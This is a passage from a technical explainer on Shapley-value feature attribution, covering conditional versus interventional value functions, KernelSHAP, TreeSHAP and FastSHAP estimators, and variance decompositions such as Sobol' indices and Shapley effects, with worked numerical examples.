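The interventional attributions are 1 and 3, the same as the model's coefficients. The conditional attribution of x1 is the average of its marginal contributions over the two orders, which are 1 + 3α when x1 comes first and 4 − (3 + α) = 1 − α when it comes second. This average is 1 + α. The attribution of x2 is 3 − α, so the sum is still 4. With a correlation of 0.5 the attributions are 1.5 and 2.5, and as the correlation approaches 1 they approach 2 and 2.

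Readers can't tell from the conditional attributions how the model uses each feature. If x1 and x2 both get about 2, the coefficients could be 2 and 2, or they could be 1 and 3 if the two features have a correlation close to 1.

#### Credit for features the model never reads

Conditional attributions can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. In Sundararajan and Najmi's example, a model with inputs x and y returns y². Almost every row of the data is (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers, so the average prediction is about 2.5. One very rare row is (5, 5), where the prediction is 25. Since x is 5 only in that row, x = 5 implies y = 5. Either feature alone therefore raises the expected prediction from about 2.5 to 25, and each gets half the increase, 22.5/2 = 11.25. The interventional attributions are 0 for x and 22.5 for y.

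The null player axiom still holds, because it concerns the value function, and in the conditional game adding x to the empty coalition changes its value a lot. Sundararajan and Najmi object that people who cite the axioms usually want a guarantee about the model f, which the conditional value function doesn't provide. An auditor who sees a large attribution for a prohibited feature may wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

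Sundararajan and Najmi also raise a practical objection to conditional averages. If you compute them directly from the data, you average over the rows that match the input on the known features. With continuous features, usually no other row matches. Every non-empty coalition then has the value f(x), so the first feature in each ordering gets the whole total, and averaging over the orderings gives all the features equal attributions. They trained a linear model on ten features from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the features, but the other seven also got nonzero conditional attributions. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features got identical attributions.

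One remedy is to count nearby rows as matches, but the attributions then depend on how "nearby" is defined. Another is to model the conditional distributions, though Kumar and colleagues note that an exact calculation would need 2^d of them. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) estimates the missing conditional distributions with large models designed for tabular data. The equal attributions for all ten features are thus a failure of one estimator, but the credit for features the model does not read remains even when the distribution is known exactly.

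#### Baseline Shapley

Sundararajan and Najmi's own proposal, Baseline Shapley, avoids distributions altogether. It is the single-reference comparison that Merrick and Taly average over, with one baseline input supplying all the missing values. Sundararajan and Najmi prove a uniqueness theorem for it, with axioms that concern the model itself. Besides efficiency, linearity, symmetry and a zero for any feature the model ignores, the theorem needs two more conditions because features can take many values:

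- Affine scale invariance: changing a feature's units, say from Celsius to Fahrenheit, must not change the attributions.
- Demand monotonicity: if the model's output never falls when a feature rises, then raising that feature must not lower its attribution.

The theorem's uniqueness result depends on demand monotonicity. If a proportionality condition replaces it, Integrated Gradients becomes the unique method instead. For the function (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46, while Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36. Both pairs sum to 216. The theorem also does not determine which baseline to use.

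#### Answers to unrealistic questions

Baseline Shapley and other interventional methods may evaluate the model on a mixture of input and reference values that could never occur. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a dataset whose third feature is the product of the first two. If the first two values come from the input and the third from a random row, the third will almost certainly not equal their product. Such inputs don't appear in the training data, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary, but the explanation depends on that output.

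*Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2021) argues that this makes interventional attributions easy to manipulate. Suppose two features are always equal in the data, and one model returns the first while another returns the second. The models agree on every input that can occur. Interventional attributions give all the credit to the feature each model returns, whereas conditional attributions split it equally between the two features for both models.

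Frye and colleagues tested this on census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two models made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data. The new model's interventional value for sex, combined over the whole dataset, was zero. The two models had similar conditional values.

The zero is correct for the second model if the question is whether changing only the recorded sex would change the output. It is badly misleading if the question is whether the model's predictions still carry information about sex, since other features can stand in for the missing one. The conditional value can reveal such a stand-in by giving credit to sex even when the model doesn't use it directly. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this a false alarm, while Frye and colleagues want it from an audit.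 However, an auditor can't use the conditional value to determine whether the model reads sex directly.

#### Choosing between them

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the choice between interventional and conditional attributions depends on the application. One of their two experiments uses a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution and set the top ones, up to ten, to their average values. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because in a model that is linear in log-odds, a feature's interventional attribution is exactly how much the log-odds fall when that feature is set to its average. Still, the experiment shows how much less an applicant could reduce their predicted risk by following the conditional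 ranking.

In the other experiment, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking did, because it gave some credit to genes the lasso had left out. Replacing the lasso with an elastic net, a variant that spreads its weights over correlated features, made the interventional attributions spread the credit as well.

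This view seems right, but both approaches still have difficulties. An applicant who wants to know what the model does with income still gets an answer based partly on applicants who could not exist, and a biologist still has to estimate conditional distributions. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, calls the choice "not a settled matter" and says that the two approaches estimate different quantities.

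Some other value functions use a causal diagram. *RelShap* (2026) covers the case where one feature determines another, as a full postcode determines a city. Knowing the postcode then fills in the city, but not the reverse. In the paper's linear example, half of the determined feature's interventional attribution moves to the feature that determines it, and the total stays the same.

Users of SHAP's tree explainer may choose a value function without noticing. By default, the explainer uses an interventional value function if the user supplies background data. Otherwise, it weights each path through the trees by how many training examples followed it. Frye and colleagues found that Tree SHAP doesn't reliably give conditional values, even though this second option looks like a conditional calculation.

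### Which features are the players?

The attributions also depend on the list of players, even when the model, the baseline and the output stay the same. Kumar and colleagues consider a dataset that contains the same feature twice. Suppose first that the model is f = xA·xB, evaluated at (1, 1), with two independent features that average zero. Whichever feature comes second gets the full amount, as with the product term in the running example, so the attributions are 1/2 each.

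Now add a third column, xC, that is an exact copy of xB, and use the conditional value function. Knowing xC is as good as knowing xB. The value is therefore 1 as soon as xA and at least one of the copies are known. In the six orders:

| Order | xA | xB | xC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
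| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The copy adds no new information and leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but xA's attribution rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The two copies together get only 1/3, less than xB got alone. Each ordering of the features gives xA the full 1 unless xA comes first, so its attribution keeps rising with more copies and reaches 9/10 when nine identical columns replace xB.

The effect depends on the interaction. For the additive model xA + xB, the copies would split xB's earlier attribution, and xA's would stay at 1. The effect also depends on the value function. If the model never uses xC, the interventional attributions stay at 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

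Sharing credit between features can change their ranking, even when the sharing is otherwise harmless. Suppose late payments account for 1.0 of an applicant's score gap and heavy borrowing for 0.6, with no interaction between them. If late payments appear in two identical columns, each column gets a conditional attribution of 0.5, and heavy borrowing ranks first.

Strongly correlated features have a similar effect to exact copies, which are rare in real data. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using health records of 25,535 people. The model didn't use body mass index, but when they added it as a player in the conditional game, it received credit and the other features' attributions became smaller.

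Conditional attributions are also linear as long as the players stay the same. Sundararajan and Najmi report a violation of linearity because the players change in their comparison. At the point (5, 5) in their data, y gets 22.5 for the model y² and 0 for the model x, but 13.25 for the sum of the two models. The first two figures come from games with a single player each, and the third from a game with two. If both features are players in all three games, y gets 11.25 for y² and 2 for x, which add up to 13.25.

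One solution is to treat related columns as a single player. Sudjianto and Burakov do this with a customer's credit balance, credit limit and utilization, because utilization is the balance divided by the limit. Changing only one of the three would create a record no customer could have, so grouping them also keeps some impossible inputs out of an interventional calculation.

Any grouping of features has to happen before the total is divided. In the example above, xB and xC get 1/2 if they form one player, but their separate attributions sum to 1/3. Both explanations add up to 1, so someone has to decide whether to treat the model as having two inputs or three.

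### What a study should report

The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a checklist of ten items for any study that relies on attributions. Four of them cover the choices in this section:

- the model and the exact output, such as a log-odds score or a probability
- what counts as a feature, and how the study groups features
- the baseline input or reference distribution
- the value function

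The remaining six are the path or sampling method, the axioms the method satisfies, the approximation error and random seeds, a sanity check, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and the known ways the method can fail in that setting. When two methods seem to disagree, the survey proposes first checking that both explain the same output for the same features, then comparing their value functions and baselines, and then measuring the approximation error of each. The methods really disagree only if all of these match.

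The checklist calls for researchers to disclose their choices but does not prescribe them. For tabular data, though, the survey recommends reporting interventional values by default, and discussing conditional values when the dependence between features is structural, as when one column is a function of another.

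## How do the algorithms make the numbers add up?

The model, baseline, value function and players together determine the Shapley attributions. But calculating them exactly for d players can require the values of all 2^d coalitions, and each value may itself be an average over many reference inputs. With 30 features as players and 100 reference inputs, that means more than 100 billion runs of the model. Except for a few types of model, attributions are therefore estimated from a small sample of coalitions. Most of the popular algorithms still return attributions that add up to exactly the right total.

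### Sampling whole orders

The simplest estimator averages the marginal contributions over a random sample of orders. The contributions in any order add up to v(N) − v(∅) by the telescoping argument, so the estimates have the right total even after a single order.

In the running example, f = x1 + 2·x2·x3 at the point (1, 1, 1), the true attributions are all 1. Suppose a program picks the orders x1, x2, x3 and x2, x3, x1. In both, x3 comes after x2 and gets the full 2 from the product. The estimates are 1, 0 and 2, which sum to 3 as they should, but those for x2 and x3 are each off by 1.

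A simple improvement is to follow each order with its reverse. Averaging the order x1, x2, x3 with its reverse gives 1, 1 and 1. The result is exact here because the only interaction is between two features, and each of them comes later in one of the two orders. With interactions among three or more features, reversing only reduces the error. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, call this antithetic sampling and cite evidence that it works about as well as much more complicated schemes.

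The terms cancel only if the program uses the same number for a coalition both times it appears, at the end of one step and the start of the next. Suppose the program estimates v({x2, x3}) twice, with fresh random references each time, and gets 2.1 and then 1.9. In the order x2, x3, x1, the contributions become 0, 2.1 and 1.1, which sum to 3.2 instead of 3. Storing and reusing each value restores the total and halves the number of evaluations.

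Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method gives up the guarantee by picking separate orders for each feature. With one order per feature, x1 gets 1, while x2 and x3 each get either 0 or 2, independently of each other. The sum can therefore be 1, 3 or 5, and is guaranteed to be right only on average over many runs. Separate orders let the program use its samples where they are most useful. For example, x1 contributes 1 in every order, so one sample is enough for it.

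This freedom matters more as the number of features grows. Chen and colleagues compared estimators on three XGBoost models whose exact Shapley values they could calculate. With 10 and 79 features, a version of KernelSHAP, which guarantees the sum, approached the exact values fastest. With 280 features, two methods that sample each feature separately and don't guarantee the sum were fastest. They think this is probably because these methods stop wasting samples on features that contribute almost nothing.

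### KernelSHAP's constraint

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced together with SHAP, gets the attributions from a regression. It fits the linear explanation model to the coalition values by minimising

Σ over all S of w(S) · [ φ₀ + (sum of φᵢ over i in S) − v(S) ]²,

with the weights

w(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ],

where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, the best-fitting coefficients are the Shapley values.

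The formula divides by zero for the empty coalition, where |S| is 0, and for the full coalition, where d − |S| is 0, so both get infinite weight. Any error at either coalition would make the loss infinite, so the fit has to satisfy φ₀ = v(∅) and φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_d = v(N). LIME uses finite weights, so its fit can differ from the model's prediction.

In practice, programs impose these two equations directly. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write out the solution. Let z be a column of ones and zeros that marks which features are in a coalition. Let A be the average of z·zᵀ and b the average of z·(v(z) − v(∅)), with each coalition counted in proportion to its finite weight. If **1** is a column of ones, the attributions are

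φ = A⁻¹b + A⁻¹**1** · [ v(N) − v(∅) − **1**ᵀA⁻¹b ] / (**1**ᵀA⁻¹**1**).

A⁻¹b is the regression solution without the constraint on the sum. The square bracket is how far that solution's sum falls short of the total, and the remaining factors divide the shortfall among the features. In the running example, the six coalitions other than the empty and full ones all have weight 1/3. The unconstrained regression gives each feature 0.6, for a total of 1.8. The shortfall is 1.2, so each feature gets another 0.4 and ends up with 1.

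With many features, KernelSHAP fits only a sample of coalitions, but it always evaluates the empty and full ones, so the constraint holds however small the sample is. Suppose the sample is {x1} and {x1, x2}, each with a value of 1. Attributions of 1, 0 and 2 fit both values and the total perfectly, but they are wrong in the same way as before. If the program also evaluates the complements, {x2, x3} and {x3}, the best fit becomes 1, 1 and 1. Covert and Lee recommend pairing coalitions this way and found that it speeds up convergence.

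The total is correct from the start, so it can't be used to decide when to stop sampling. Covert and Lee instead estimate how much the attributions would vary if the program ran again with different samples. For a version of KernelSHAP that they prove is unbiased, this variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes four times as many. They still recommend the original version because, although they couldn't prove it is unbiased, its bias was negligible in their experiments and its attributions varied much less.

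### Exact values for trees

Decision trees allow an exact calculation of Shapley values. A tree puts an input through a series of tests, each on one feature, until the input reaches a leaf, which holds the output. Suppose a tree for scoring loan applicants tests income first and gives 0 to everyone with a low income. It then tests the debt of the others and gives 0 if it is high and 100 if it is low. In the training data, half of the applicants have a high income, and four fifths of those have low debt.

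When a feature is unknown, the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP follows both branches of its test and weights each by its share of the training data. With neither feature known, the baseline is 1/2 × 4/5 × 100 = 40. For an applicant with a high income and low debt, knowing only the income gives 80, knowing only the debt gives 50, and knowing both gives 100. Income contributes 40 if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its attribution is the average, 45. Debt contributes 10 if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its attribution is 15. The two attributions sum to 60, which is the prediction of 100 minus the baseline of 40.

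If the dataset had another 1,000 columns, this tree would still test only two features. All other features would be null players with attributions of zero, and the calculation would still need only four coalitions.

A deep tree may test too many features for a program to list every subset of them. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) presents an algorithm that instead moves down the tree and records what proportion of the subsets of each size reaches each leaf. Subsets of the same size have the same weight in the Shapley formula, so the algorithm can handle them together. Its running time grows with T·L·D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the depth. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives T·L·M·2^M for the direct method of listing every subset, where M is the number of features. With 100 trees of depth 6, 64 leaves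 each and 50 features, the first expression is about 230,000 and the second is about 360 billion billion. Because Shapley values are linear, the algorithm can explain each tree separately and add up the results.

TreeSHAP needs no correction to make the attributions add up, because they are the exact Shapley values of the chosen value function.

The shap library, the standard software for SHAP, also offers a faster approximation that uses a single order. In the loan example, the expected score goes from 40 to 80 after the income test and to 100 after the debt test, so income gets 40 and debt gets 20, which still add up to 60. According to SHAP's documentation, this option puts too much weight on the lower tests in a tree, and here it gives debt 20 instead of 15.

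### Neural networks and FastSHAP

Neural networks have no comparable general shortcut. DeepSHAP, the method in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, passes attributions back through a network as DeepLIFT does and enforces the sum at every layer, but the result can still differ from the Shapley values. For example, the output of the unit ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) rises from 0 to 2 when the input changes from the reference (0, 0) to (2, 1). DeepLIFT's basic rule divides this rise in proportion to the changes in the inputs, giving x1 about 1.33 and x2 about 0.67. The Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5, because x1 alone raises the output to 1 while x2 alone doesn't raise it.

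*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains a second neural network to predict the attributions. The training minimises KernelSHAP's squared error over many inputs at once, so it needs no true Shapley values. The trained network then produces all the attributions for a new input in a single pass.

The attributions a₁, …, a_d that a network predicts rarely add up to v(N) − v(∅). FastSHAP corrects this by adding δ/d to each one, where δ = v(N) − v(∅) − (a₁ + … + a_d) is the shortfall.

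This is the smallest change that restores the sum, if squared distance measures the size of a change. Any set of changes that adds up to δ can be written as cᵢ = δ/d + uᵢ, where the uᵢ add up to zero. The sum of the squared changes is then

Σ cᵢ² = δ²/d + (2δ/d) · Σ uᵢ + Σ uᵢ² = δ²/d + Σ uᵢ²,

which is smallest when every uᵢ is zero.

The correction also never increases the sum of squared errors between the attributions and their true values. The corrected and true attributions have the same total, so the remaining errors add up to zero. The same algebra shows that the correction lowers the sum of squared errors by exactly δ²/d.

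Suppose the network predicts 0.9, 1.6 and 0.2 in the running example:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 1.01 |
| Corrected | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.98 |
| True | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

The shortfall is 0.3, so each feature gets another 0.1. The total is now right and the squared error has fallen by 0.03, but x2 is further from its true value than before. The correction can also give credit to a feature that the model ignores. If the network had correctly predicted zero for such a feature, it would get a share of the shortfall anyway. (The same equal split appears in some rivals to the Shapley value, which a later section covers.)

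The correction helps more when it is applied during training as well as afterward. On a bankruptcy dataset with 96 features, Jethani and colleagues measured an average distance from the true values of 0.0408 without the correction and 0.0407 when they applied it only after training, so nearly all of the error was in how the network divided the total among the features. Applying the correction during training as well reduced the distance to 0.0295. On census data, the three distances were 0.050, 0.041 and 0.023, in the same order. Correcting during training probably makes the network's task easier because it only has to learn how to divide the total.

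### Inputs with hundreds or thousands of features

Jethani and colleagues also explained image classifiers, dividing each image into 196 regions. They left out the correction for these experiments, so nothing forced the attributions to add up. Even so, hiding the regions that FastSHAP ranked highest reduced the classifier's accuracy more than hiding the top regions from any other method they tested, including KernelSHAP. This test depends only on the ranking of the regions, so it doesn't show that the attributions were close to the Shapley values.

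FastSHAP's main advantage is speed. On one of the two image datasets, KernelSHAP took about 454 minutes to explain 1,000 images, while FastSHAP took under three seconds after about 694 minutes of training. At those rates, FastSHAP takes less total time, including training, when there are more than roughly 1,500 images to explain.

Text is even harder because it can have so many players. If every word in a 1,000-word prompt is a player, evaluating one ordering of the words takes about 1,000 runs of the language model and gives one marginal contribution per word. These attributions already add up exactly, but each rests on a single observation. Treating sentences or paragraphs as players requires fewer runs but gives a coarser explanation.

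Recent work tries to make estimates more accurate without using more evaluations of v. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* derives a common formula for the main part of the error in many existing estimators. The formula is accurate once the number of sampled coalitions grows slightly faster than the number of features, which is a tiny fraction of the 2^d possible coalitions. The paper's own estimator, EASE, first uses some samples to fit a simpler function that approximates v and whose Shapley values are easy to calculate. It then uses more samples to correct for the difference between this function and v. In the paper's experiments, EASE had a lower mean squared error than existing estimators with the same number of evaluations.

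Estimates from this kind of method don't automatically add up, but they do if the simpler function equals v on the empty and full coalitions and the program uses the same function and samples for every feature. Summing the Shapley values of all the features cancels the weights on every other coalition, so errors in the function's values for those coalitions can't affect the total.

### What a sum check can detect

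By default, the shap library checks that a tree model's attributions and the baseline prediction add up to the model's output. According to SHAP's documentation, the check can catch unforeseen errors, but it runs only when the user explains the model's margin, which is the log-odds for an XGBoost classifier. Users who do their own check can wrongly conclude that the sum is off if they compare a total in log-odds with a predicted probability.

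The library's check has also raised false alarms. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list two fixes from March 2025, one for tolerances that were too tight and one for an integer overflow. In May 2026, the developers fixed incorrect totals for some multiclass XGBoost models. The GPU version had not preserved the constants that XGBoost adds to its outputs. A constant cancels out of every marginal contribution, so an error in the constant alone makes the check fail without changing any attribution.

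A correct total is weak evidence that the individual attributions are correct. If a bug swapped the attributions of income and debt in the loan example, the total would still be 60. KernelSHAP and whole-order sampling guarantee a correct total, so checking the total for these methods can only reveal programming errors.

The sum is more informative about errors when the algorithm doesn't force it to be correct. A shortfall of δ means that the squared errors of the d attributions add up to at least δ²/d, though the actual total can be much larger. In the FastSHAP example, the bound is 0.03 but the total is 1.01, because the errors in x2 and x3 mostly cancel when the attributions are added. A developer who plans to correct the attributions should still record the shortfall first, since the correction erases it.

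Other errors come from the coalition values. Olsen (2023), in *Precision of Individual Shapley Value Explanations*, simulated data with eight features, for which the true conditional attributions can be calculated to any precision. For every estimation method, the errors were largest for inputs far from the centre of the training data, where there are few examples for learning how the features depend on one another. Most methods still identified the most influential features, so Olsen considers a rough ranking safer than using the exact numbers in further analysis.

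Even exactly calculated attributions can be unstable if the model rests on little data. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) keeps a tree's tests fixed and calculates how far its attributions could move if a few more training examples with unknown labels were added. If 3 of the 5 examples in a leaf are positive, the leaf's output is 0.6, but two more examples could move it anywhere from 0.43 to 0.71. With 300 positives out of 500, two more examples would barely change it. For each version of the tree, the attributions add up exactly to that version's prediction minus its baseline.

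## How is variance divided in the same way?

So far, the total to be divided has been one prediction minus a baseline. But Shapley values add up for any value function, so the total can also describe a whole population, such as how well a regression fits, how much a model's output varies from case to case, or how much a model's features reduce its errors.

### Dividing the fit of a regression

R² is the proportion of the variance in an outcome that a regression accounts for. If the predictors are uncorrelated, each one adds the same amount to R² whenever it enters the regression, so R² is easy to divide among them. Correlated predictors account for some of the same variance, and whichever enters first gets the credit for it.

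Suppose y = 2·x1 + x2 + noise, where x1 and x2 each have a variance of 1, the correlation between them is 0.5, and the noise has a variance of 3. The predictors account for 4 + 1 + 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 7 of the total variance of 10, so R² is 0.7. A regression on x1 alone has an R² of 0.625, and one on x2 alone has an R² of 0.4.

To divide the 0.7, let v(S) be the R² of a regression fitted using only the predictors in S. Then x1 contributes 0.625 if it comes first and 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.4625. The share of x2 is the average of 0.4 and 0.075, or 0.2375. The shares sum to 0.7.

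Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, traces this method to a 1980 textbook by Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, eleven years before the paper that Pintér names as the first. Statisticians call the method LMG, after the textbook's three authors.

Kumar and colleagues list William Kruskal, along with Lipovetsky and Conklin, among those who used the Shapley value to divide R². But the main proposal in Kruskal's 1987 article is slightly different. It averages over all orders the proportion of the *remaining* variance that each predictor explains. In the example, x2 explains 0.075 of the 0.375 that x1 leaves unexplained, or 20%. These percentages refer to different remainders, so their averages don't add up to R²:

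| Measure | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² of the predictor alone | 0.625 | 0.400 | 1.025 |
| Loss of R² when the predictor is removed | 0.300 | 0.075 | 0.375 |
| Kruskal's average | 0.5625 | 0.300 | 0.8625 |
| LMG (Shapley) | 0.4625 | 0.2375 | 0.700 |

The shares do add up under an older rule, which Hoffman proposed in 1960. It multiplies each predictor's standardized coefficient by its correlation with the outcome, which gives 0.5 and 0.2 here. Grömping rejects this rule because it can give a predictor a negative share. If the model were y = 2·x1 − 0.5·x2 + noise, the predictors would account for a variance of 3.25, and Hoffman's rule would divide it into 3.5 and −0.25.

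LMG shares are never negative, because adding a predictor never lowers R². In the same model, the shares are about 3.03 and 0.22. Lipovetsky and Conklin turned to the Shapley value partly because correlated predictors that seemed useful were getting negative contributions.

*Shapley Decomposition of R-Squared in Machine Learning Models* (Redell, 2019) extends the idea from linear regression to any machine-learning model. It divides R-squared, the proportion of variance that the model explains, among the model's features.

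### Sobol' indices

Engineers have a related problem with computer simulations. A simulation may have dozens of uncertain inputs, such as the strength of a material or the flow of a river, and engineers want to know which of them cause the output to vary. The study of this question is called global sensitivity analysis. Engineers usually do it without outcome data and analyze only the variance of the model's own output.

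The standard tools are Sobol' indices, which come from a decomposition called the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance). When the features are independent, it splits the model into separate pieces:

f(x) = f_∅ + Σ over all non-empty subsets u of f_u(x).

The constant f_∅ is the average output. The piece for a single feature is the average output when only that feature is known, minus f_∅. The piece for a pair is the average output when both features are known, minus f_∅ and the two single-feature pieces, and so on for larger subsets. In the running example, f = x1 + 2·x2·x3 with independent standard normal features, the only nonzero pieces are x1 and 2·x2·x3.

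The pieces are uncorrelated, so the variance of f is the sum of their variances, σ² = Σ σ²_u, where σ²_u is the variance of the piece for u. In the example, x1 has a variance of 1 and 2·x2·x3 has a variance of 4, so the total is 5.

A feature has two Sobol' indices. The first-order index is the variance of the feature's own piece divided by the total variance. The total index also includes the variance of every other piece that involves the feature. The first-order index corresponds to paying each partner what he or she would earn alone, and the total index corresponds to paying what the company would lose without that partner, the two schemes that failed for Ann and Ben.

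Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, write out what the indices sum to:

- First-order indices: 1 − (Σ of σ²_u over subsets with two or more features) / σ², which is at most 1.
- Total indices: (Σ of |u|·σ²_u over all subsets) / σ², which is at least 1.

The sum of the first-order Sobol indices omits every interaction. The sum of the total Sobol indices counts an interaction between two features twice, one between three features three times, and so on. Both sums equal 1 only if the model has no interactions.

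### Shapley effects

In 2014 the statistician Art Owen proposed dividing the variance with the Shapley value instead. The value function is

v(S) = Var(E[f(x) | x_S]),

which is the variance explained by the features in S. E[f(x) | x_S] is the average prediction given the values of those features, and Var measures how much this average varies across the population. With no features known, the average is a constant and v(∅) = 0. With all of them known, v(N) is the full variance of f. A feature's Shapley value in this game, divided by the full variance, is its Shapley effect.

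When the features are independent, v(S) is the sum of σ²_u over all subsets u that lie inside S, so each σ²_u appears once every member of u is known. In any order of arrival, the last member of u to arrive therefore gets all of σ²_u. Each member is equally likely to be last, so each gets σ²_u / |u| on average. Adding up these parts gives Owen's result:

Shapley effect of i = (1/σ²) · Σ over all subsets u that contain i of σ²_u / |u|.

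In the running example, x2 and x3 split the interaction's variance of 4 equally:

| Index | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Shapley effect | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Total | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

The attributions for the prediction at (1, 1, 1) were all equal, but x2 and x3 each account for twice as much variance as x1 across the population.

With independent features, a feature's Shapley effect always lies between its first-order and total indices. *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* concludes that Shapley effects are needed in this case only if the gap between the two indices is large. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (Goda, 2020) attributes the popularity of Shapley effects mainly to their summing to the overall variance.

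### Credit for a feature the model never uses

When features are correlated, the variances of the pieces in a functional ANOVA may not sum to the model's variance. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, show what happens if one applies the usual steps to correlated features. For f = x1 + x2, where both features have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5, the steps give main effects of 1.5·x1 and 1.5·x2 and an interaction of −0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2, even though the model only adds its features. The variances of these pieces are 2.25, 2.25 and 0.75, which sum to 5.25, but the variance of f is only 3.

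The usual inequalities can also reverse. Either feature alone explains 2.25 of the total variance of 3, so the first-order indices are 0.75 each and sum to 1.5. Removing either feature reduces the explained variance by only 0.75, so the total indices are 0.25 each and sum to 0.5.

A more careful version of the ANOVA handles some kinds of dependence between features, but Owen and Prieur point out that it excludes even normal distributions with nonzero correlations and can give a feature negative importance.

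In 2016, Song, Nelson and Staum proposed using the Shapley value here too and introduced the name "Shapley effects". The value function is still meaningful when features are correlated, and the shares still add up to the total variance. They are also never negative, because knowing more features never reduces the variance explained. In the example, each feature gets half of the variance.

Like conditional attributions, Shapley effects can give credit to a feature the model ignores. For example, the model f = x1 never uses a second feature, x2. Both features are normal with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. x1 explains all the variance of f, so v({x1}) = 1. Given x2 alone, the expected value of x1 is 0.8·x2, which has a variance of 0.64, so v({x2}) = 0.64.

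| Order | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x2, x1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1 |

For any correlation ρ, the effects are 1 − ρ²/2 and ρ²/2.

The dependence need not involve normal distributions. Owen and Prieur discuss a model of a sea turtle's weight based on whether it is carrying eggs and whether it is male. Suppose 20% of turtles are carrying eggs, 50% are male, carrying eggs adds 10 kg, and sex has no separate effect on weight. Knowing whether a turtle is carrying eggs explains the entire variance of 16. Knowing only its sex explains 4, because males never carry eggs and 40% of females do. The Shapley values are therefore (16 + 12)/2 = 14 for eggs and (4 + 0)/2 = 2 for sex, so sex has a Shapley effect of 2/16 = 1/8.

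Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues call this behaviour "Shapley's joke" in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022). They consider it useful for some purposes and a drawback for others.

It is useful for deciding what to measure. If x1 is expensive to measure, an engineer can measure the cheaper x2 instead and still remove 64% of the uncertainty about the output, so it would be a mistake to treat x2 as worthless. Owen and Prieur make a similar case with f = 1,000,000·x1 + x2, where x1 is always 1,000,000 times x2. The model appears to depend almost entirely on x1, but either feature determines the output completely, so they find it reasonable that both get equal credit.

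Shapley effects can mislead the engineer when the goal is to find features the model could do without. A model that never uses x2 loses nothing if x2 is deleted, yet x2 has an effect of 0.32. A feature that the model barely uses can also receive a lot of credit. Cho and Joseph consider f = x1 + x2 + 0.001·x3, where x1 and x3 have a correlation of 0.9 and x2 is independent of both. The Shapley effect of x3 is 0.2028.

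For regression, Grömping argues that whether a predictor with a coefficient of zero deserves a share depends on what causes what. In the example f = x1, suppose x2 influences x1. Changing x2 would then change the output, and a share of zero would hide that. If x1 influences x2 instead, changing x2 would not change the output. Both situations can produce the same correlation and the same Shapley effects, so an analyst can't tell from the data behind the 0.32 which of them holds.

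When features are dependent, Shapley effects need the same hard-to-estimate distributions as conditional attributions. *Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs* (2026) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a way of sampling from distributions that are hard to sample directly. The paper combines this sampling with random feature orders and proves that the estimates are unbiased under suitable conditions.

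### Proportional marginal effects

Herin and colleagues propose an alternative that also divides the whole variance but gives nothing to features the model does not need. It uses the proportional value, another rule from game theory. With two players, each gets what they would earn alone, and they split any surplus in proportion to those amounts. Ann would earn 60 alone and Ben 20, so Ann gets three quarters of the surplus of 20. Their shares are 75 and 25, compared with Shapley shares of 70 and 30.

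Applying this rule to the variance explained doesn't help. When f = x1 and the two features have a correlation of 0.8, x1 alone explains all of the variance and x2 alone explains 0.64 of it. Their proportional shares are 0.61 and 0.39, so x2 gets even more than before, although f doesn't use it.

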